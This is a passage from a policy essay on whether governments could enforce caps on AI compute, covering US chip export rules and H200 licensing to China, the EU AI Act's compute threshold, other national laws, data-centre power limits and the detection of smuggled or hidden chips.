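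Several of the objections were sound, regardless of who made them. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods move freely between all of them. Iceland and India would each have been allowed 49,900 H100s' worth of chips, despite having about 400,000 and 1.4 billion people. Most middle-tier countries would never have come near their limit, while the few with large data-centre plans could have reached it quickly. Gibson Dunn also doubted that BIS could enforce its growing claims over goods made outside the United States. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the whole arrangement "sweeping" and "interventionist" because it governed how many chips buyers could have, where they could install them and how they had to secure them.

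But most of these faults concerned how the rule treated particular countries. BIS could have moved Poland to the top tier or given India a larger allocation and kept the rest. Instead, it promised a replacement, but no general one has appeared. The Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule on global access to AI chips in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, according to *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026).

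An agency does not always drop a volume limit that an industry dislikes. The administration that dropped the Diffusion Rule's allocations also put a volume limit into the H200 rule and capped rented compute in November. Both of those limits targeted China, whereas the Diffusion Rule's allocations restricted friendly countries, and few people in Washington had a strong reason to defend that. A cap on American developers might also have few defenders, because it would restrict companies that officials regard as being on their side.

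BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and wrote that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). There is therefore no evidence on whether countries would have kept to their allocations, or whether buyers would have set up separately owned companies to multiply the small-order allowance. As in the H20 case, an announcement alone lifted the restriction, 18 months before BIS removed it from the regulations.

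### Opening the Chinese market to the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip and AMD its MI325X chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). Five weeks later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

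To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's chip has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so it only just qualifies. BIS probably set the limits to admit the two chips Trump had already named. Nvidia's full-size Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, exceed both limits.

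An exporter must also certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers
- total exports of the product to China and Macau will stay within 50% of its American sales
- no military or weapons user will get the chips or rent time on them
- the buyer screens its own customers and has described its physical security
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment

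The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, so it was planning for a steady trade.

The new policy covers only chips exported from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial when the same chips go to China from another country. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so a seller has to import them into the United States first to qualify for the new policy. On 14 January, Trump put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money on imports instead. The government therefore earns more when BIS licenses more sales. On $2.4 billion of sales, the duty could reach $600 million if it applied to the full sale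 price.

Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that this change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* goes further, saying that he "successfully lobbied" the administration. This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for the Diffusion Rule, because it identifies the lobbyist and what he wanted. But Trump may have had other reasons, since he had just met President Xi and had a fee to gain. Nvidia also did not get everything it asked for. Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reports that the administration did not grant its request to sell Blackwell chips to China.

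### A limit that follows American sales

The regulation sets the volume limit by comparing the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau with the total TPP of the same product shipped for use in the United States since it first went on sale there. News reports usually simplify this to half of what Nvidia ships to American customers, which is roughly right.

Suppose American customers had received 1 million H200s by the time Nvidia applied for a licence. Nvidia could then send up to 500,000 to China, including any it had already sent. If American customers received another 400,000, the limit would rise to 700,000. Because the limit is based on total shipments, it would never fall, even if those customers scrapped their old chips. It would stop rising once they had switched to newer products.

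The limit therefore depends on American sales of one chip, not on the growth of the whole industry. The rule is less clear about whether newer chips could get their own limits. BIS's summary restricts the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when it published the rule, but the amended regulations don't appear to repeat that condition. If BIS follows the regulations rather than its summary, a chip launched later could qualify as long as it stayed under the two ceilings, and each American sale of that chip would allow more exports to China.

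A limit set as a share of all American AI chip sales would grow much faster. Mathur reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in the year to October 2026. The table shows what would happen under a 50% limit if American customers bought 1 million chips in the first year and then doubled their purchases every year.

| Year | American purchases that year | American total | Limit for China |
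| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 0.5 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| 3 | 4 million | 7 million | 3.5 million |
| 4 | 8 million | 15 million | 7.5 million |

China's limit grows fifteenfold in three years without anyone amending the rule. America keeps twice as many of these chips as China throughout, but as with the AI Frontiers proposal, nothing limits the total number. Tying the limit to domestic sales also gives chipmakers less reason to lobby for a higher percentage, because selling more at home already raises the limit.

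It is hard to tell whether the 50% limit ever held back a sale. If Chinese companies did order more than 2 million H200s, as AI Frontiers reported, Nvidia could have filled those orders only after shipping more than 4 million H200s to American customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing restricts imports of the chip to encourage companies to buy Chinese ones.

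The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be about 12 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a friendly country such as Poland over three years. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If Nvidia shipped all those chips under the January policy, and BIS applied the 50% limit properly, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million H200s. Outsiders can't check this against Nvidia's reported sales, because the company does not separate the H200 from other chips of the same generation.

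The figure also fits poorly with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would pay for about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies getting 10,000 each. The stock in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion at the same price. Nvidia may have sold much of that stock in other quarters or not yet counted it as revenue, or the estimate may be wrong.

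On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and left them out of its forecasts. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, in a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's Chinese business. BIS had released its rule on rented compute on 16 November. CBS News quotes an analyst who thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. Giving up the sales cost Nvidia little, since they made up about 2% of its revenue.

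The January policy appears to remain in force, so a new chief executive could apply to resume sales. In the policy's first ten months, Beijing's import restrictions and Nvidia's own decision visibly held back sales, but there is no public evidence that the 50% limit did. Exporters may have stayed below the limit only because China wouldn't let more chips in. If so, this period is a poor test of how a volume limit holds up when both buyer and seller want to exceed it.

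### One department that promotes and restricts exports

The Commerce Department also has a programme to increase AI exports, the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help. The department's International Trade Administration, which helps American companies sell abroad, runs the programme, while BIS decides on licences for the chips.

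The two tasks don't necessarily conflict. Every package must comply with export controls, and other departments review BIS's licence decisions. An American company that builds and runs a data centre for a friendly government may be easier to supervise than a local buyer who orders the same chips through a distributor. The programme could help enforcement if officials made support conditional on good records of where the chips are and who uses them.

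The danger is greatest when officials have discretion over a licence. BIS has to refuse an application that would exceed a fixed allocation, but in a case-by-case review an official can give more weight to an export that the department has promoted, without any change to the regulations. The same commerce secretary is responsible for both exports and refusals, and a large export deal is easier to show to voters than a sale that didn't happen. BIS generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders can't compare how often it refuses promoted packages and ordinary sales. If published figures showed similar refusal rates for similar buyers, there would be much less reason to worry.

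Officials already defend licensing decisions with arguments one would expect from the trade promotion side of the Commerce Department. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying that the new policy would support American jobs and manufacturing. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

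The mixture predates this administration. Under the Export Control Reform Act, national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. BIS quoted that passage in the Diffusion Rule when explaining why companies should have 120 days to prepare. The delay was reasonable for such a complicated rule, but it meant the limits had not taken effect when the next administration decided to drop them. In January 2026, BIS cited American leadership in AI again, this time as a reason to let China buy more chips.

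BIS credits the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that some of the pressure for stricter controls now comes from outside the Commerce Department. It is unusual for an agency to announce that others wrote its rule, and WilmerHale takes the credit as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The disagreement may have been about BIS's legal authority or relations with Malaysia rather than export sales.

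A cap meant to slow AI development everywhere would put the department in a harder position than either of these limits did. Licensed sales to China brought Nvidia about $2.4 billion in a quarter when its total revenue was $115.8 billion. A cap on training or chip purchases in the United States would affect many of the customers who provide the rest of that revenue, and officials couldn't defend it as a way to keep America ahead. It might attract other supporters, such as voters who fear AI, but they played little part in the dispute over chip exports, so neither case shows how much they could achieve.

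## Can laws that promote the AI industry carry a limit?

AI laws in the EU, California, New York and South Korea each set a threshold for training compute, but none forbids developers to exceed it. Singapore and Ireland ration electricity for data centres, and India rents out subsidised chips. These governments also want their AI industries to grow, so their rules impose reports, tests or queues instead of bans. To turn any of these rules into a cap, a legislature would have to change the consequences of exceeding the limit and find an agency willing to refuse companies that want to exceed it.

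### The EU's presumption

A proposal to amend the AI Act, published by the Council of the EU, describes the Act's purpose as promoting "innovation and the uptake of AI" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's compute threshold serves the second of these aims. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and identifies those that may pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU.

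Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that used less. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes this threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before a large run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance.

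The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Publishing the model's weights does not exempt the developer from these duties.

A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk, for instance because it is less capable than the most advanced models. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission holds that they make a model's risk acceptable rather than absent. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act as requiring both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. On that reading, a developer could concede the first and dispute the second.

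This right of reply makes sense for a presumption, but it would be awkward in a cap because the applicant would have no finished model to test. The comparison is also with the most advanced models, so as those improve, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP becomes easier to excuse even though it is no less dangerous.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is much quicker than ordinary legislation and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page says the threshold should be adjusted for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The treaties let the EU's legislators delegate only non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission could move the threshold to 10^26 but could not turn the presumption into a ban.

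So far the EU has not changed its compute threshold for "systemic" AI models, which was still 10^25 after the July amendments. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophic risks from AI, also favoured a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to cross the threshold and the Commission still had not committed to an update.

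This doesn't prove that a number in an industry-friendly law can withstand lobbying, because neglect explains it about as well. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that put the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the tasks the Commission had decided to postpone. The pressure was also mild compared with what a cap would attract, because a company that crosses this threshold has to spend some staff time but doesn't have to give up a model.

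### Restricting one model at a time

The European Commission has a power that looks more like a limit. It may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to its *Article 93* page. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. A company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

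If the Commission used this power against every model above 10^27 FLOP, each request would have to be "necessary and appropriate", and a company could challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel it. The Commission would struggle to defend a policy based on compute alone, because the Act treats compute as evidence about a model and lets the developer contest it. A request would be easier to defend if tests had found a serious danger. The power could therefore limit particular models, but the limit would depend on test results, and compute would only help officials decide which models to examine.

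It would also come too late to cap compute. Article 2(8), in the original text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this as leaving pre-training (the main, large training run) outside the Act. The Commission expects to be told about such runs in advance, but a duty to give notice of a future product is much easier to reconcile with the exclusion than an order to stop developing it. The exclusion was deliberate, since Recital 25, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the Act should not undermine research and development.

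Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company keeps for itself. Apollo Research thinks there is a case that the Act applies once a company uses an AI system internally. *Beyond Training* (2026) refers to carve-outs for internal deployment that make oversight harder. The disagreement matters because a company worried about a recall could use its most powerful model for its own research and never sell it in Europe.

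The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission said its AI Office would still start with technical talks with developers and use formal powers if the talks were not enough. The unit holding those powers had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It also relies on developers' own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify such figures.

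### Whether a market law can ban training

The EU based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws to make the single market work. An opponent of a cap would argue that a ban on training does nothing for that market. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a directive on tobacco advertising partly for this kind of reason, holding that Article 114's predecessor gave the EU no general power to regulate.

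But in 2016 the same court upheld a ban on menthol cigarettes. National rules on flavoured tobacco already differed and were likely to diverge further, and the court allowed the EU to remove that obstacle to trade by banning the product everywhere. A training cap could probably survive on the same reasoning if member states had begun to adopt different limits. None appears to have done so, which makes the legal case weaker for now.

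The AI Act already bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and the 2026 amendments added more bans. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the new regulation delays most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028 and eases several burdens on smaller companies. It also forbids the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and extends the AI Office's supervision. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendments for a general pause in AI regulation.

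So a law meant to help business can contain an absolute prohibition. But this law's bans cost the large AI companies very little, and few people would defend the banned products, whereas a compute cap would prohibit what those companies have raised money to do.

To include a compute cap, the Act would need to cover training before a model reaches the market, forbid runs above the limit without a permit, and let the AI Office stop a run in progress. These changes would have to go through the full legislative procedure. The 2026 amendments were fast-tracked, with a deadline that many companies wanted to postpone, and still took eight months from proposal to publication.

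### Numbers in other AI laws

South Korea set the same compute threshold as California and New York, ten times the EU's. All three have much smaller penalties than the EU.

| Law | Compute figure | What it triggers | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
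| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework and risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million in revenue, a published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
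| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and reduction throughout the model's life, with results sent to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan, AI promotion law | None | No duties tied to compute | None |

The Korean figure comes from a decree under the Act, whose criteria also include how advanced and how risky a model is. The ministry can fine a developer that disobeys an order to correct a violation, but it promised to hold off on fines for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 law is the most purely promotional. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, calls for companies to cooperate, and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice.

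These fines are too small to enforce a cap, so a legislature that added a ban to one of these laws would also have to raise the penalties. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $175 million in rented compute, on the estimate used earlier for Sacks's objection. California's maximum fine would add less than 1% to that cost, and the Korean fine would add about 0.01%.

Two American state legislatures have tried to ban the release of dangerous AI models, but neither ban became law. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which Mondaq describes as a later version of that bill, relies on disclosure and has no such bar. New York's legislature passed a similar bar on deployment in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after agreeing on amendments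 that removed the bar and brought it close to California's law. The laws enacted in both states kept a compute threshold.

Both bans depended on a judgment about risk, which companies said was too vague to follow. A flat compute cap would be clear, but Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their cost and size instead of the danger of their use. That objection would apply more strongly to a cap. A state cap would also have to cover training in other states, so it would face a challenge under the US Constitution's protection of interstate commerce.

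The thresholds also apply only to training. *Beyond Training* compared the compute-threshold regimes and found that none imposes a duty on inference, the running of a finished model. A cap on data-centre electricity would cover both training and inference.

### Limits in megawatts

Singapore has come closest to a hard ceiling on data centres. It stopped approving new ones in 2019, when the industry was using about 7% of the country's electricity. In 2022 it replaced the pause with a competition. Two agencies, the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, invited bids for about 60 megawatts of new capacity, in sites of 10 to 30 megawatts, and judged them on energy efficiency and economic benefit. They received more than 20 bids and in 2023 chose four, totalling about 80 megawatts, from Microsoft, Equinix, GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance.

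The limit was binding while it lasted, because a company that lost the competition could not build. It also drove construction elsewhere. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, became one of the world's fastest-growing data-centre markets, and many of its customers would have preferred Singapore. The government has kept raising the ceiling. It announced at least 300 more megawatts in 2024 and opened a second competition, for at least 200, in December 2025.

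Ireland's energy regulator sets the country's limits on data centres. From 2021, it told grid operators to judge data-centre applications by whether the local network had room and whether the site could supply its own power or cut its demand. In practice, this stopped most new connections around Dublin. By 2024, data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity. A December 2025 policy lets large sites connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand and, after a transition, cover 80% of their annual use with new Irish renewable power.

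That policy lets a company build as large as it likes if it pays for a power station. Some developers in Ireland had already responded to the earlier limits by asking to connect to the gas network and generate their own electricity. A grid limit meant to restrain compute would have to cover private generation too, or the richest companies would be the first to avoid it.

Texas law restricts the timing of large users' power use more than the amount. A 2025 statute lets the grid operator make new sites of 75 megawatts or more cut their use in an emergency. A data centre that had to shut down completely for 100 hours in a year would lose about 1% of that year's compute.

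Malaysia plans to collect data that officials could use to enforce a cap. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their imports of GPUs (the type of chip used for most AI work) and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could check each figure against the other. If a site declared 5,000 H100s but steadily drew 10 megawatts, the chips would leave about 5 megawatts unaccounted for. The operator may have other equipment there, but an inspector would know to ask about the difference. However, disclosure doesn't stop anyone from installing more chips, and Malaysia has not announced a cap.

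The table shows how quickly a fixed cap in megawatts comes to allow more compute as chips become more efficient. It starts from 10,000 H100s on a 10-megawatt site and assumes that cooling and other equipment take the same share of power whichever chip is used.

| Chip and launch year | 16-bit operations per second for each watt of rated power | Compute on a 10-megawatt site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100, 2020 | 0.78 trillion | about 5,500 H100s' worth |
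| Nvidia H100, 2022 | 1.41 trillion | about 10,000 H100s' worth |
| Nvidia GB200 equipment, 2024 | 2.1 trillion | about 14,700 H100s' worth |

The permitted compute grew to about 2.7 times its original level in four years with no change to the permit. At that rate, 28% a year, it doubles in just under three years. The owner has to replace its chips to get this growth, which is expensive, but owners of sites that can't expand have the strongest reason to do so.

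Energy efficiency rules make a site's power connection even less effective as a limit on compute. Singapore required bidders to use no more than 1.3 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computers. A site that improves from 1.6 to 1.3 can run 23% more computing equipment on the same connection. An energy regulator should still want that improvement.

Megawatts are a poor measure of AI in other ways. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and found no published study of how often such a method would raise a false alarm. Small training runs also use far too little power to draw a grid regulator's attention. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to need a permit under Scher and colleagues' treaty, but used only about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average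 of 150 kilowatts.

An electricity limit is still a useful backstop because it is hard to evade at the scale of the largest runs. A permit could impose a tighter cap if it stated the site's maximum aggregate TPP and required the owner to report each replacement of chips. Planning and grid authorities would usually need new powers to do this, because their conditions normally have to relate to land, noise, water or the network, and a dangerous model can be trained at a small, quiet site without causing problems in any of these areas.

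### Conditions on subsidised compute

When a government pays for access to chips, it can decide who uses them and for how long. India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has arranged access to about 38,000 chips. Private data-centre companies own them, and start-ups, universities and public bodies apply to use them at a subsidised price. Officials can therefore set a maximum number of hours for each project and stop the project when it reaches that limit. They don't need a separate way to detect use, because the companies bill the programme by the hour.

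Sarvam AI, a start-up chosen to build an Indian language model, received 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that allocation provides about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is two and a half times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a twentieth of the largest publicly estimated training run. A condition in the award letter could have kept Sarvam below the EU's threshold, but it would have had no effect on a company that never applied.

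Those companies matter far more than the national programme. Google announced in 2025 that it would build a gigawatt-scale data-centre campus in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. One gigawatt can power roughly a million H100s, about 26 times the number of chips in the national programme. California's SB 53 contains the same division, since it also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for research. Rationing time on CalCompute would not limit any private cluster in the state.

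Subsidies can carry conditions that reach beyond the activity they fund. A company that accepts money for a factory under the American CHIPS and Science Act must agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, even with its own funds, and may have to repay the award if it does. A government could require anyone who takes subsidised compute to keep all their training below a limit, including training they pay for themselves. The leading developers could refuse the subsidy, so the condition would mainly bind start-ups and universities, which need the help but are the least likely to reach the limit.

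### Whether an agency that promotes an industry can refuse it

American history supports the view that the same agency should not both promote and regulate an industry. The Atomic Energy Commission controlled nuclear power from 1946, and from 1954 it was also supposed to encourage a commercial industry. Critics accused it of playing down safety problems in reactors, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a separate regulator. In 1996, after a crash that killed 110 people, Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel. The Interior Department broke up its offshore drilling agency after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, partly because the agency collected revenue from the companies it inspected.

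These cases are weaker evidence against the double mandate than they seem. They show that politicians blamed it when they acted after accidents or scandals, but nobody counted the promotional agencies that enforced their rules without incident.

Singapore is one counterexample. The Economic Development Board exists to attract investment, yet it helped to run a competition in which most bidders lost. Electricity and land were scarce, so refusing one company left room for another that might bring more jobs, and the limit improved the board's bargaining position. A cap on a country's total compute would have the same effect, because officials could allocate the compute to favoured companies. A cap on the size of a training run would not, since refusing one company's run frees nothing for anyone else.

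American fisheries are harder for the sceptics to explain, because the agency in charge, like BIS, belongs to the Commerce Department. The National Marine Fisheries Service is supposed to support a productive fishing industry, and it also sets annual catch limits. Regional councils, on which fishing interests are well represented, propose those limits, but since a 2006 change in the law they may not exceed what their scientific advisers recommend. The agency reports that more than 90% of the fish stocks it can assess are now free from overfishing.

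So a department focused on growth can enforce a volume limit for years when the statute doesn't let the department set the limit. But part of the fishing industry wants the limit enforced, because a crew that accepts a limit this year can expect more fish later. An AI company that gives up a training run gets no larger run in return, and any benefit from avoiding a catastrophe goes to everyone, including competitors who opposed the cap.

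The EU's AI Office and South Korea's science ministry are more exposed than the fisheries service because both promote the industry they supervise and have discretion over what to demand from a company. The Commission also wants up to five AI "gigafactories" in Europe, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If those chips matched the H100, one site could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. If the EU set a cap at that level, the Commission would have to enforce a limit that its own project could break.

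## Can regulators find compute outside the limit?

An agency willing to enforce a cap still has to know where the chips are. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten divided that job into three tasks: monitoring known data centres, controlling where new chips go, and finding hidden chips. They expect the third to fail first as limits get lower. Export controls have had a different problem, which is delay. In the most prominent recent case, American officials knew which company to investigate but took about two years to restrict it.

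### Known sites, new chips and hidden ones

Monitoring a known site mostly requires access. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can watch the chips, meters can record power use and network traffic, and auditors can rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If doubts remain, the authorities can cut the power. A lower limit costs more to enforce because it brings more sites under supervision, but it doesn't make each site harder to monitor.

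Regulators could also control new chips, because so few factories make them. They could follow each chip from the factory to an approved data centre, refuse transfers to anywhere else and, as a last resort, stop production. Thieves might still take chips in transit, and small thefts matter more under a low limit. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

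When chips are hidden, regulators don't know whom to inspect. Each time the limit falls, they have to search smaller buildings, of which there are far more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Outsiders can locate some AI chips using permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used these sources to find sites holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner doesn't always show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

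They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, though the bound is very loose. A million H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic could complete the largest publicly estimated training run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in about two weeks. The missing chips are probably spread among many owners, but the public figures aren't enough to prove it.

Satellites can search a country without its permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or very large chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only about 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so that combination is unusual. At 1 megawatt, a site's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. In a 2025 test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre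 above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

Four small sites are weak evidence for a threshold of exactly 10 megawatts, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test didn't include owners who were trying to hide their sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Electricity records would help where a utility cooperates, because AI chips draw power steadily day and night, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too.

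Satellites could therefore help to enforce the cluster ban in *A Narrow Path*, which starts at about 10,000 H100s. They could not help to enforce the much lower American rental limit or Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s, which use about as much power as two home car chargers.

### How many chips get past export controls

Estimates of smuggling into China give some idea of how well officials can track chips already under strict control. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). That was the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They had to rely on indirect evidence, such as reports of individual deals, so the width of the range is more informative than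 its midpoint.

Expansión reports that the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that 276,000 chips would be smuggled in 2026. The institute assumed that smugglers would obtain 4% of the chips American companies planned to make, which implies planned production of 6.9 million. The estimate would double if the true share were 8%.

Researchers have documented far fewer chips. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips on Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is at most several thousand chips, even if many were cheaper graphics chips. The larger estimates could still be right, because competent smugglers leave few records.

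Estimates of China's total compute are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s in April 2026, using two separate methods, one based on supply and one on what Chinese developers would need. ChinaTalk was confident only that the figure was right to within a factor of ten, and named smuggling and rented compute as the main unknowns. The Institute for Progress put the 2026 total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

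ChinaTalk first estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute. By November, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* had lowered the estimate to about a fifth. If a treaty limited China to a national total of 3 million H100s, outsiders using these estimation methods couldn't tell whether China was complying.

### Prosecutions and the people who bring them

The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Prosecutors say an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). They allege that about $510 million of these servers went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that the conspirators used replica servers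 to deceive inspectors. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

If the servers cost about $40,000 per chip, $510 million would buy nearly 13,000 chips. If the allegation is right, about 9% of the estimate for all of 2024 went through one company in a few weeks, which makes an annual total above 100,000 more plausible.

Other cases have been smaller. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. President Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In November 2025, prosecutors brought charges over chips that allegedly travelled through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. These cases show that investigators can find large shipments,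 but not what share of such shipments they find.

ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a discussion with two former White House officials, argues that export controls still need their "BNP Paribas moment". In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for breaking American sanctions, and other banks became much more careful. No chip company has faced a comparable penalty.

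BIS has limited means to impose a cap. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 financial year to cover every kind of controlled export. The intermediary in the March case allegedly spent 13 times that on servers, though Congress has since raised BIS's budget. BIS doesn't appear to publish how many of its several hundred employees work on AI chips. KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* reported in April 2025 that federal cuts had hobbled the agency, that several senior staff had left in February, and that a lack of staff was delaying new controls. That report is now 20 months old and relies partly on an unnamed source.

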